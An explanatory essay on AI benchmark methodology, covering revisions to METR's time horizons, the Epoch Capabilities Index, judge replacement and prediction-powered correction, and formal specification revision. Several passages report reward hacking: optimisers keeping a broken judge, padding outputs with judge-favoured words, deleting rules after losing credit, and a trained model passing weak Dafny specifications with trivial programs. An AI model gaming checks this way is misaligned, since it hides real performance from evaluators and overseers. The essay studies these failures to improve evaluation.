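On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in the statistical model. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. The agents' results did not change, but removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models' horizons less (METR, 2026).

A flatter curve raises a strong model's horizon and lowers a weak model's. Suppose a strong model solves 90% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon is 9 hours if β = 1, but 15.6 hours if β = 0.8, because the curve falls more slowly from the same point to 50%. A weak model that solves 10% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of about 6.7 minutes if β = 1 and 3.8 minutes if β = 0.8. The mistake therefore exaggerated the gap between old and new models.

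The sensitivity to slope can produce odd results even without the mistake. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's data and replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The altered record is strictly better, but the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

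METR also tried giving all models the same slope. That version predicted results on held-out groups of tasks best, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. This value should be compared only with other models' values from the same version, so it doesn't show by itself that Opus 4.6 is worse than an earlier model.

Leaving out the publicly available tasks had an even larger effect. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' values changed by no more than 10%. One would expect this if the public tasks had leaked into Opus 4.6's training data. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. On one of these tasks, Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised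 them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. This is plausible, but results on new tasks of the same kind would be better evidence.

Even a single strong model's score is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the suite had too few tasks that the model failed.

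### Why the trend is steadier than the scores

Some errors shift every horizon without affecting the trend. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would double, but the number of days between doublings would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

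But an error that grows with task length changes the trend. For example, stronger people might have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. The trend can change when the scores of weak and strong models shift in opposite directions, as they did in the move to Time Horizon 1.1.

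Equal ratios of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses item response theory on data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI depends on human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but otherwise rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in time horizon from GPT-4 (about 3.5 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) may come from this flat stretch.

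The new suite soon became too easy as well. In February, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR published another revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer to complete, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

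Longer coding tasks can extend the old scale if METR's estimates of human time are good enough. Adding tasks that need judgement is a bigger change because it alters what the test measures. Suppose a model solves 80% of long coding tasks and 10% of judgement tasks. It scores 73% on a suite of 90 coding tasks and 10 judgement tasks, and 45% on an equal mix. Linking the two totals would treat that difference as a change in difficulty, so a separate score for each kind of task would be more informative.

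### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. No model has taken all of them, and the early benchmarks are mostly too easy for new models, so the index depends on models that have taken several. It uses a formula like that of item response theory, in which each benchmark acts as an item. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, the model's expected score is

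σ(α(C − D)).

Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together. If GPT-4 was tested only on old benchmarks and a new model only on new ones, the two can still be compared through models tested on both.

An old model's score can therefore change even if nobody tests the model again. Suppose a model scored 73% on a benchmark with α = 1 and an estimated difficulty of 1, which implies a capability of 2. If new results from other models later raise the estimated difficulty to 1.2, the same 73% implies a capability of 2.2. Each benchmark has less effect when there are many of them. For example, OpenAI's o1 has a score of 142.3 in one edition of Epoch AI's tables and 142.7 in a later one.

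The choice of zero and unit can also move scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Suppose their estimated capabilities are 1 and 3, so that each unit is worth 10 points, and another model at 2.2 gets 142. If new results raise GPT-5's capability to 3.2, GPT-5 still gets 150 by definition, but each unit is now worth only 9.1 points. The other model drops to 140.9. (The metal kilogram was fixed by definition in the same way.)

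Comparing two models therefore requires scores from the same edition. A 0.4-point difference between o1's scores in different editions doesn't reflect a change in o1, and a new model that beats o1's old score by 0.3 may be behind o1's current score. The same caution applies to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which takes its values directly from METR and so needs updating when METR revises them.

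The choice of models also affects the trend. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, used Anthropic's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that the increase came from including more of Anthropic's unreleased models. The interval covers both figures, so the increase is weak evidence of faster progress. Outsiders also cannot run the unreleased models to check how they would score on Epoch AI's index.

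### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments whose rules a system must work out by acting in them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. Astra scored 99.9% on the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

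The model and the benchmark were the same, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness, apart from variation between runs. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July. A plot of the best score by date could show a rise of 32.5 or 69.7 points in six weeks, depending on the harness, and more than half of the larger rise would be due to the second harness. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models.

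The standard harness is better for comparing models, though it may hold back a model trained to manage context in a particular way. The provider's harness gives a better idea of what a customer could get from the whole product. To compare Astra with Opus 5 as products, ARC Prize would have to run Opus 5 with features that Anthropic designed for it. Opus 5's gain from those features is unknown and could be much smaller or larger than Astra's.

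The record of past scores on ARC-AGI-3 has changed too. ARC Prize's March 2026 paper reported a best score at release of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April revision changed this to 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The difference hardly matters for measuring progress since then, but anyone who says a new model is "100 times better than the best at release" should say which version they used, because that could mean 37% or 50%.

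METR chooses a harness for each model by trying several on a small development set of tasks, then uses the chosen one on the larger test set. This reduces the risk that an unsuitable harness makes a model look less capable than it is. But the resulting time horizon describes the model and harness together, and METR may get better at finding harnesses over time.

### Rerun, link or start a new series

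The most direct solution is to rerun old systems on the new version, but this is expensive, and developers withdraw models. Evaluators should therefore run models on drafts of new tasks while the models are still available. METR did this with an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, which it ran on the new tasks using the old harness. Evaluators who can rerun only a few models should choose them from across the whole range of ability, since a link between old and new scores based only on strong models may be wrong for weak ones.

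Keeping some items in both versions takes fewer resources, but these common items have to remain informative. If every current system solves an item, its difficulty could be anywhere below their abilities, so it adds almost nothing to the link between the two sets of scores. Common items are also the oldest, so they have had the most time to leak. Evaluators can keep a private set of items of varied difficulty for linking.

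Starting a new series makes sense when too few usable items and systems are common to both versions, or when the new version measures something else. The old scores then stay on the old scale. No line joins the two series, because a trend through unlinked points is not evidence of progress, even though people dislike the interruption.

Linking errors accumulate if each version connects only to the one before it. With a first link of A₁ and B₁ and a second of A₂ and B₂, an old ability x becomes

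A₂(A₁x + B₁) + B₂.

An error in B₁ is therefore multiplied by A₂. If every A is 1 and every B has an independent error of about 0.1, the total error after nine links is about 0.1 × √9, or 0.3. But if leaked items push every link down by 0.1, the errors add up to 0.9. Leaks tend to cause errors in the same direction because they lower the old systems' converted scores, so a long chain can show steady progress when there has been none.

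Maintainers can check a chain of links by linking the newest version directly to a much older one. Suppose the chain converts an old ability of 2 to 3.4, but rerunning a few old models on the newest version gives 3.9. Then the chain, the direct link or both are inaccurate, and the new systems' lead over the old ones is uncertain by at least half a unit. Maintaining the direct link may take extra work, such as storing old models and the software that runs them.

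For each score, the maintainers should publish the versions of the items, harness and statistical model used. They should also publish the common items' difficulties on both scales (without the items, if those are private), the link and its error, and a list of the systems they didn't rerun. Any comparison across versions should include the link's error. If two abilities differ by 0.5 with an error of 0.2, and the link adds an independent error of 0.3, the combined error is √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36. The difference could then easily be due to chance.

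METR's tracker does much of this. It keeps both versions of the time horizon, a dated log of changes, the raw data and the analysis code. ErnestScribbler could reanalyse the horizons because METR had published its data. However, people who cite the results can still confuse the versions. Newsroom America writes that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months, for 2019 to 2025. The figure of about four months comes from the revised suite and covers models since 2023.

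The maintainers should also choose the link, including the rule for dropping common items, before they score the new system. In the example with three common items, the new system looks better than the old one if the leaked item is kept and worse if it is dropped. Someone who chose the link after seeing the score could therefore pick the result they preferred.

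## Replacing an automated judge

Replacing the judge can also make scores incomparable, even when the items, the harness and the statistical model stay the same. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which human engineers would accept 70. One automated judge accepts those 70 and 10 faulty ones, while another accepts 60 of the 70 and no faulty ones. Each judge agrees with the engineers on 90 patches, but the agent scores 80% with the first and 60% with the second. A company that switched from the first judge to the second would see the score drop 20 points with no change in the agent or in the judge's accuracy.

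### Why a small change makes a new instrument

A judge consists of a language model, a prompt, usually a rubric, and code that turns the model's answer into a score. A change to any of these can change the verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six versions of a judge that rated 54 code repositories on a five-point scale. The first version matched the reference rating on 25 repositories. Four rewrites of the rubric and instructions left the number between 23 and 25. The sixth version left the rubric unchanged but made the model write its reasons before its rating instead of after it, and the number rose to 28.

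Wahi concludes that structural constraints work where better-worded rubrics don't. The evidence is thin. It comes from a gain of five repositories in single runs with one model family, and a language model supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings. Still, the evidence shows that evaluators can't assume a change is harmless just because the rubric is the same.

A flaw in the scoring code can also make a broken judge look better than a working one. In an early prototype of Wahi's, a program that rewrote the judge's prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring code couldn't read the resulting judge's output, so it silently entered a 3 for every rating. The original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program kept the broken judge.

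Evaluators may not know that their judge has changed, because companies that sell access to models can update them without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes setting aside some outputs with human labels before monitoring starts and having the judge rate them again at intervals. If an agent's acceptance rate falls from 80% to 70% while the judge's verdicts on the labeled outputs stay the same, the agent or its tasks have probably changed. If the judge also accepts fewer of the labeled outputs, at least part of the fall comes from the judge. The method can miss a change in the judge that affects only new kinds of output.

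Using a second model to check the judge is riskier. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that models that evaluate each other can come to agree while moving away from human judgement, for example by all rewarding fluency over accuracy. It recommends checking judges against human labels or the outcome of the task.

### Labelling changes the labellers' criteria

Human labels aren't entirely stable either. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) presents a tool that helps people write automated checks for a language model's outputs. The tool suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs, and selects the checks that agree best with those grades. In a small qualitative study, Shankar and colleagues noticed that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. They called this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on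 the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them down beforehand.

For example, an engineer labels 200 patches and at first accepts any patch that works. After 80 patches, she sees a fix that copies the same 50 lines into four files, and she starts rejecting such copying. If one patch in ten copies code this way, about 8 of her first 80 labels contradict her final standard. A judge that applies the final standard perfectly would match about 192 of the 200 labels, and one that differs only in accepting copied code would match about 188. If she had changed her standard after 120 patches instead, these numbers would be reversed, and the worse judge would score higher.

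She can avoid this by settling her criteria on a practice set and then labelling everything again in random order. She need not be forbidden to change her criteria, since the final ones may well be better than the first. The practice set should contain outputs from several systems, with the systems' names removed, because a developer who sees only its own agent's patches could come to regard that agent's habits as acceptable.

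*Who Drifted* requires frozen labels, which prevents later drift but also preserves the labellers' original criteria. Frozen labels can also be wrong. Wahi reports that a program for loading human labels marked contract clauses as compliant whenever a certain string was missing. An agent lost credit for correctly flagging a contract that lacked the required tax clauses, and the program that was improving the agent then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

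### Do judges favour related models?

A judge that gives higher marks to answers from its own model family may do so because those answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how earlier researchers tried to separate preference from quality, for instance by using tasks with verifiable answers.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own answer to a medical question with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the models probably respond to a shared style or to the kinds of evidence they prefer.

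*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same preference in every model it tested that handles both images and text. It also found a preference in 9 of 12 pairings of a Qwen judge with another Qwen model. If each pairing were a coin toss, 9 or more would show a preference about 7% of the time, so this result is only suggestive.

Other results on self-preference are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a LLaMA judge gave their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher, respectively, than the other judges did, while a Qwen judge gave its own family a rate 2.8 points lower. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern among its frontier judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model in data on "AI-AI bias",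 but did find that the judges shared a preference for model-written text.

Own-model preference therefore seems common but not universal, and its size depends on the task and the method. Outside judges can help reveal it, but evaluators need human labels to detect a preference that all the judges share.

Even a judge's small preference for agents from its own model family can reverse a ranking when the judge is replaced. Suppose two agents from different families are equally good, and each family's judge adds three points to the score of its own family's agent. Replacing one judge with the other turns an agent's three-point lead into a three-point deficit.

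### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judges

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly replaces its judges. The program improves AI agents by having a language model edit their code. It keeps many versions and develops the promising ones further. The name refers to biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

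Iacob and colleagues had a reason not to keep one judge throughout. When they kept the same judge for an agent that writes scientific papers, it ended up accepting all 75 of the agent's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

Each saved version contains agents that do tasks, such as a paper writer, and judges, such as a paper reviewer. It also contains an editing agent that can rewrite both. At the start, the program freezes one reviewer, which alone judges the writers' papers until the next checkpoint. This period is called an epoch. At each step, the program either edits a version or tests one. It prioritizes versions whose descendants do well, since the benefit of an edit may appear only in later versions.

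The edits also produce new reviewers, the challengers, whose judgments don't affect the writers' scores during the epoch. The program tests them on a fixed set of cases with known labels. For papers, the labels are real acceptance decisions, and for mathematical proofs they are human grades. For code, they are accept-or-reject labels from human code reviews in one experiment and test results in another. The editing agent sees results only from separate training cases.

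At the checkpoint, the program compares the current reviewer with the challengers on the labelled cases. If a challenger scores higher, it becomes the frozen reviewer for the next epoch. If they tie, the current reviewer stays.

After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old judge and keeps the rest. A coding agent with 40 test results and 20 verdicts from the old code reviewer would keep the 40, lose the 20, and get new verdicts when the program next tests it. In a control run without erasure, the ranking of the versions hardly changed after a replacement, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new rankings, because the old verdicts still determined which agents ranked highly. A leaderboard that averages scores from two judges has the same problem.

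Repeating the erased evaluations takes time, so the program spaces its checkpoints further and further apart. Each comes ρ times as late as the one before. A checkpoint after c evaluations can make the program repeat at most c of them. With a total budget of B evaluations, the repeats therefore add up to at most

B + B/ρ + B/ρ² + … = ρB/(ρ − 1).

Iacob and colleagues used ρ = 2 and a budget of 12,288, which gives a limit of 24,576. The actual total, with checkpoints at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192, is 16,383. With a checkpoint after every 100 evaluations, the worst case would be about 750,000. The drawback of wide spacing is that a bad late choice lasts, since the judge chosen at evaluation 8,192 stays in use for the last third of the search.

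### What the promotion rule guarantees

To compare judges, the program scores each one by a value that its true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, rather than by its raw accuracy. If a judge matches S labels and misses F, and every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, its true accuracy has the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F). The score is the 5% quantile of this distribution.

Suppose the old judge matches 160 of 200 labels and the challenger matches 168. The old judge's distribution is Beta(161, 41), with a 5% quantile of about 0.749. The challenger's is Beta(169, 33), with a 5% quantile of about 0.792, so the program promotes the challenger.

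In a July 2026 blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues write that the program promotes a challenger only when "we are fairly sure it is statistically better". The rule doesn't ensure this. If both judges have the same number of labels, the quantile rises with every additional match, so the judge with more matches always wins. A challenger with 161 matches would also win, by 0.754 to 0.749. The quantile changes the outcome only when the judges have different numbers of labels. For example, a challenger that matches 17 of 20 labels is more accurate than the old judge, at 85%, but loses because its quantile is only 0.67.

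Evaluators should use a paired test to find out whether the challenger is really better. Both judges assessed the same 200 cases, so the test uses only the cases where exactly one of them matched the label. The challenger won eight more of these than it lost. If there were 12 such cases, it won 10 and lost 2, and a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 12 tosses only 1.9% of the time. If there were 40, it won 24 and lost 16, and a fair coin would land heads at least 24 times in 40 tosses 13% of the time. The totals of 160 and 168 are the same in both situations, so evaluators need both judges' verdicts on each case.

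Showing that a challenger is more accurate than the current judge may take more labels when the two often disagree. Suppose the challenger is four percentage points more accurate, and exactly one of the two judges is right on 10% of cases. A one-sided test at the 5% level then needs about 385 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If exactly one is right on 30% of cases, the test needs about 1,150. Reusing the same labels at each checkpoint to pick the best of many challengers weakens the evidence further.

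A search program has to pick a judge, so it is reasonable for it to pick the one that seems more accurate, even on limited evidence. Replacing a public benchmark's judge should require stronger evidence, because scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

Iacob and colleagues also prove a more modest guarantee. Let Q be a judge's true accuracy on the kind of case that the labels represent, and b the score that the program uses. If b is within η of Q for every candidate, and N is the candidate with the highest b, then for any other candidate J,

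Q(N) ≥ b(N) − η ≥ b(J) − η ≥ Q(J) − 2η.

If η is 0.05 and the old judge is 80% accurate, the new one is at least 70% accurate. A replacement can therefore be less accurate than the old judge, but only by a limited amount. If each judge keeps its score, the score of the judge in use can only rise, so the possible losses don't add up over several replacements.

The guarantee covers only cases like the labelled ones. This is a limitation for the paper reviewer, which has to judge machine-written papers but has labels only for human-written ones.

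### Results for code, papers and proofs

The comparison system, HGM-H, uses a similar search with a fixed judge. On 166 held-out coding tasks from the Polyglot benchmark, the best co-evolved agent solved 119 (71.7%) and the best HGM-H agent solved 116 (69.9%), a difference that could easily be chance. However, HGM-H's search used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens as the co-evolved agent's.

On 28 held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, the co-evolved agent solved 23 at the lowest reasoning effort and 24 at the highest, while the HGM-H agent solved 21 and 23. On this benchmark, the co-evolved search used more tokens to find its best agent, 587 million compared with 429 million for HGM-H.

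The code reviewers can't have guided the DeepSWE search much. The program found its best agent after only three replacements, and every reviewer it listed before the final one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. If the gain is real, it may come from code that the agents and reviewers share, since an edit meant for one can help the other.

The final DeepSWE reviewer is better evidence for the method. It scored highest on the labelled cases and was also much stricter with new faulty patches. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with the earlier reviewer's 85%. However, it also accepted fewer of the passing ones, 47% compared with 89%.

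For paper writing, Iacob and colleagues report a much larger gain. Four automated reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer and accepted these percentages:

| Reviewer | HGM-H writer | Co-evolved writer, similar search cost | Best co-evolved writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| DGM-H | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| HGM-H | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| Co-evolved reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Mean of all four | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |
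| Mean without the co-evolved reviewer | 25.7 | 42.0 | 43.7 |

The best co-evolved writer's acceptance rate is 1.86 times that of the HGM-H writer. The fourth reviewer comes from the same search as the co-evolved writers, so it isn't independent of them. Most of the gain remains without that reviewer. The ratio falls to 131/77, or about 1.70, and in the comparison at similar search cost it falls from 1.78 to 1.64.

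No human judged any of the papers, though. All four reviewers run on GPT-5.5, like the writers, so they may have the same biases. Their standards also differ widely, with acceptance rates for the best writer's papers ranging from 5% to 86%. The HGM-H reviewer agrees most often with human decisions on human-written papers (88% of the time), and with that reviewer the gain is only 1.34-fold. The co-evolved writers are clearly better at getting papers accepted by these reviewers, but whether they write better papers is unknown.

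The co-evolved reviewer in the table came from an attempt to correct a bias. The HGM-H reviewer accepts 45% of a set of human-written papers, half of which people had accepted, but 64% to 86% of the machine-written papers. Iacob and colleagues regard this as leniency towards AI. They therefore collected the machine-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and based a quarter of each new reviewer's score on rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepts 32% of the human-written papers and 29% to 31% of the co-evolved writers' papers. It agrees with human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 84% for the reviewer it displaced.

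Equal acceptance rates show equal standards only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody has checked whether they are. The new objective treats every paper in the collection as deserving rejection, however good it is. If some are good, the program is training reviewers to reject good work. Human reviewers could check this by reading only a sample of the collection.

The results for proofs are narrower still. Each prover attempted 20 olympiad problems, and three automated graders marked each solution out of 7. The best co-evolved prover averaged 4.33, a hand-built pipeline called IMO25 averaged 4.07, and HGM-H averaged 3.73. An earlier co-evolved prover, found with less searching, only matched HGM-H. However, IMO25 earned full marks more often than the best co-evolved prover (55.0% of the time, compared with 48.3%).

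Without the co-evolved grader's marks, the best co-evolved prover loses its lead over IMO25, averaging 4.03 to IMO25's 4.08. The co-evolved grader gave full marks to 12 of the co-evolved prover's 20 proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. All three gave full marks to 11 of IMO25's proofs. We would expect this pattern if the co-evolved prover and grader had adapted to each other. But the co-evolved grader also agrees best with human grades on a separate set of proofs, so its higher marks could be right. Mathematicians could settle the question by marking the 20 proofs.

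### Approved changes that made things worse

PROCTOR, Wahi's system for improving prompts, gives its judge less power. One model diagnoses failures and another proposes a change to the prompt. Simple fixed checks then screen the proposal, for example by limiting the number of edits and making sure that the prompt still works with the scoring code. If the proposal passes, a third model, the Teacher, reads it and approves or rejects it. The Teacher can't overrule the checks. If the Teacher approves the change, the system applies it, reruns the test cases, and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen.

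Over about 50 rounds on ten sets of cases, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals. In six of these, the Teacher had approved a change and the system undid it because the pass rate fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher reads the text of a change, which doesn't reliably show what the change will do.

The log leaves out the changes that worked, so six of 13 is not the Teacher's error rate. If most of the other rounds ended with an approved change, perhaps one approval in eight made things worse. A few of the six may also be due to chance, because most of the sets had fewer than 20 cases and an unchanged prompt could gain or lose a case between runs. The log also isn't purely a record of automatic checks, because it includes the prompt with the placeholder, which Wahi says elsewhere was caught only by a human audit.

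Rerunning the cases also fails when the judge scoring the rerun is at fault. In one of Wahi's experiments, the program learned to fill an agent's explanations with vocabulary that the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects. Every rerun with that judge would have confirmed the higher pass rate.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

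Human labels can correct the average error of a judge even if there are too few of them to replace it. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to pass-or-fail verdicts. Let p̂ be the share of outputs that the judge accepts. People also label a separate random sample of m outputs. The corrected estimate is

p̂ − (1/m) Σ (judge's verdict − human label),

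where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

Suppose the judge accepts 780 of an agent's 1,000 patches, or 78%. On another 100 patches from the same agent, the judge accepts 80 and the engineers accept 70. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 10 points too high, and the corrected score is 68%.

The correction has a sampling error of its own. With n unlabelled outputs, the variance of the estimate is

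p(1 − p)/n + v/m,

where p is the judge's true acceptance rate and v is the variance of the difference between verdict and label. If the judge wrongly accepted 14 of the 100 labelled patches and wrongly rejected 4, then v = 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17. The standard error is 4.3 points, hardly better than the 4.6 points that the engineers' labels would give without any judge. The judge's 1,000 verdicts are worth only about 12 extra labels.

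A better judge adds much more. If the judge had wrongly accepted 5 patches and wrongly rejected 1, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and its verdicts would have reduced the error as much as about 170 extra labels. A very inaccurate judge can make the estimate worse than the labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that weights the judge's scores between 0 and 1, depending on how useful they turn out to be.

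The software presented there does not report judge statistics with fewer than 15 labelled items. Fifteen is only a minimum, since the first judge's standard error would still be about 11 points with that many. In simulations with no real difference, ordinary tests on uncorrected judge scores produced false positives, while the corrected tests kept to their intended error rate.

The correction must be estimated separately for each agent. If a judge overrates agent A by 10 points and agent B by 4, perhaps because A belongs to the judge's own model family, a shared correction of 7 points leaves A 3 points too high and B 3 points too low. Two equally good agents would then appear 6 points apart.

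The same method can make an old judge's scores comparable with a new one's. Suppose the new judge accepts 71% of the 1,000 patches, and 73 of the 100 that the engineers labelled. Its corrected score is 68%, the same as the old judge's. Without the correction, the published score would have fallen from 78% to 71%. The method works only if the engineers' criteria have stayed the same.

Evaluators can't use the correction to decide whether a particular patch is good, because it doesn't show which of the judge's verdicts are wrong. The correction also applies only to the kind of output that people labelled, so evaluators need new labels after a developer trains an agent to satisfy the judge.

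## Revising a formal specification

A proof checker is far more consistent than an automated judge, and it isn't biased toward programs written by a related model. But it only checks a program against a formal specification, and the people or models who write specifications make mistakes. A mistake can let useless programs pass or make good ones fail, so someone has to revise the specification. A careless revision can let every program pass.

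### What a proof checker guarantees

A program's specification usually consists of a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs for each of those inputs. If the checker accepts a program p, then for every input x that satisfies the precondition, the output p(x) satisfies the postcondition. Ordinary tests cover only a sample of these inputs.

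The checker can't verify that the two conditions express what their author meant. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) treats a specification as a set of acceptable input-output pairs. If the set contains pairs the author would reject, the specification is too weak and a wrong program can pass. If it leaves out pairs the author would accept, it is too strong and a correct program can fail. Nobody can prove that the set is exactly right, because the author's intention exists only in ordinary language.

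Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no elements out of order. For this postcondition and four possible repairs, the table shows how many outputs each accepts out of the 40 lists of at most three numbers, where each number is 1, 2 or 3.

| Postcondition | Accepted for input [3, 1, 2] | Accepted for input [2, 2, 1] |
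|---|---|---|
| In order | 20 | 20 |
| In order, with the same length as the input | 10 | 10 |
| In order, with the same numbers, however often each occurs | 1 | 3 |
| In order, and a rearrangement of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Strictly increasing, and a rearrangement of the input | 1 | 0 |

Only "in order, and a rearrangement of the input" is right. The last three postconditions can't be told apart on [3, 1, 2], but they differ on [2, 2, 1], which repeats a number. For that input, the "same numbers" version accepts [1, 2] and [1, 1, 2] as well as the correct answer, [1, 2, 2], while the "strictly increasing" version rejects the correct answer.

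A bad precondition can also make a specification useless. If someone adds the precondition that the list must have fewer than zero elements, no input satisfies it, so every program passes whatever the postcondition is. Requiring the list to be empty is nearly as bad, because a program that always returns an empty list then passes even with the correct postcondition.

### Training on weak specifications

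Language models exploit such gaps when training rewards them for it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 618 tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. The model got nothing if it changed the specification, for example by replacing the postcondition "sorted" with "true" or by requiring an empty array.

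The average reward on 265 other tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Some of that reward could come from programs that only compiled, so between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. Tan then read some of them. One task, about packing cowbells, had a postcondition that only required the result to be at least zero, and the model's program returned 0. Another task was to calculate the remaining area of a farm. The specification defined a helper function that calculated this area, and the model's program just called it.

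The cowbell specification is too weak, so a program that doesn't solve the task passes. The program that passes the farm specification returns the right area, but the specification gives away the answer, so passing isn't evidence that the model can work out the formula. A stronger postcondition would fix the cowbell task but not the farm task, which needs a rule that stops the program from calling the helper.

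Tan examined only five tasks, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from such shortcuts. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks, and kept 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, revealed little of the answer and weren't trivial. During training on these, the reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7%. The lower rewards don't measure how much the model had used shortcuts before, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new collection drew on more sources. With a training method that let the model read the verifier's messages and try again, 31.1% of its programs passed verification.

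### Examples to accept and examples to reject

People who revise a specification can test it on examples that they already know it should accept or reject. Agarwal and colleagues use four kinds: valid inputs that the precondition must accept, invalid inputs that it must reject, correct outputs that the postcondition must accept, and wrong outputs that it must reject. In the sorting example, the empty list is a wrong output for [3, 1, 2], and [1, 2, 2] is a correct one for [2, 2, 1].

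One benchmark has 581 tasks built from problems on Codeforces, a programming competition site. In each task, a model translates the problem into a specification for Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. A program then runs the specification on an average of 158 examples it should accept and 76 it should reject. Most of the examples it should reject come from "hacks", inputs that competitors wrote to break one another's programs.

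| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

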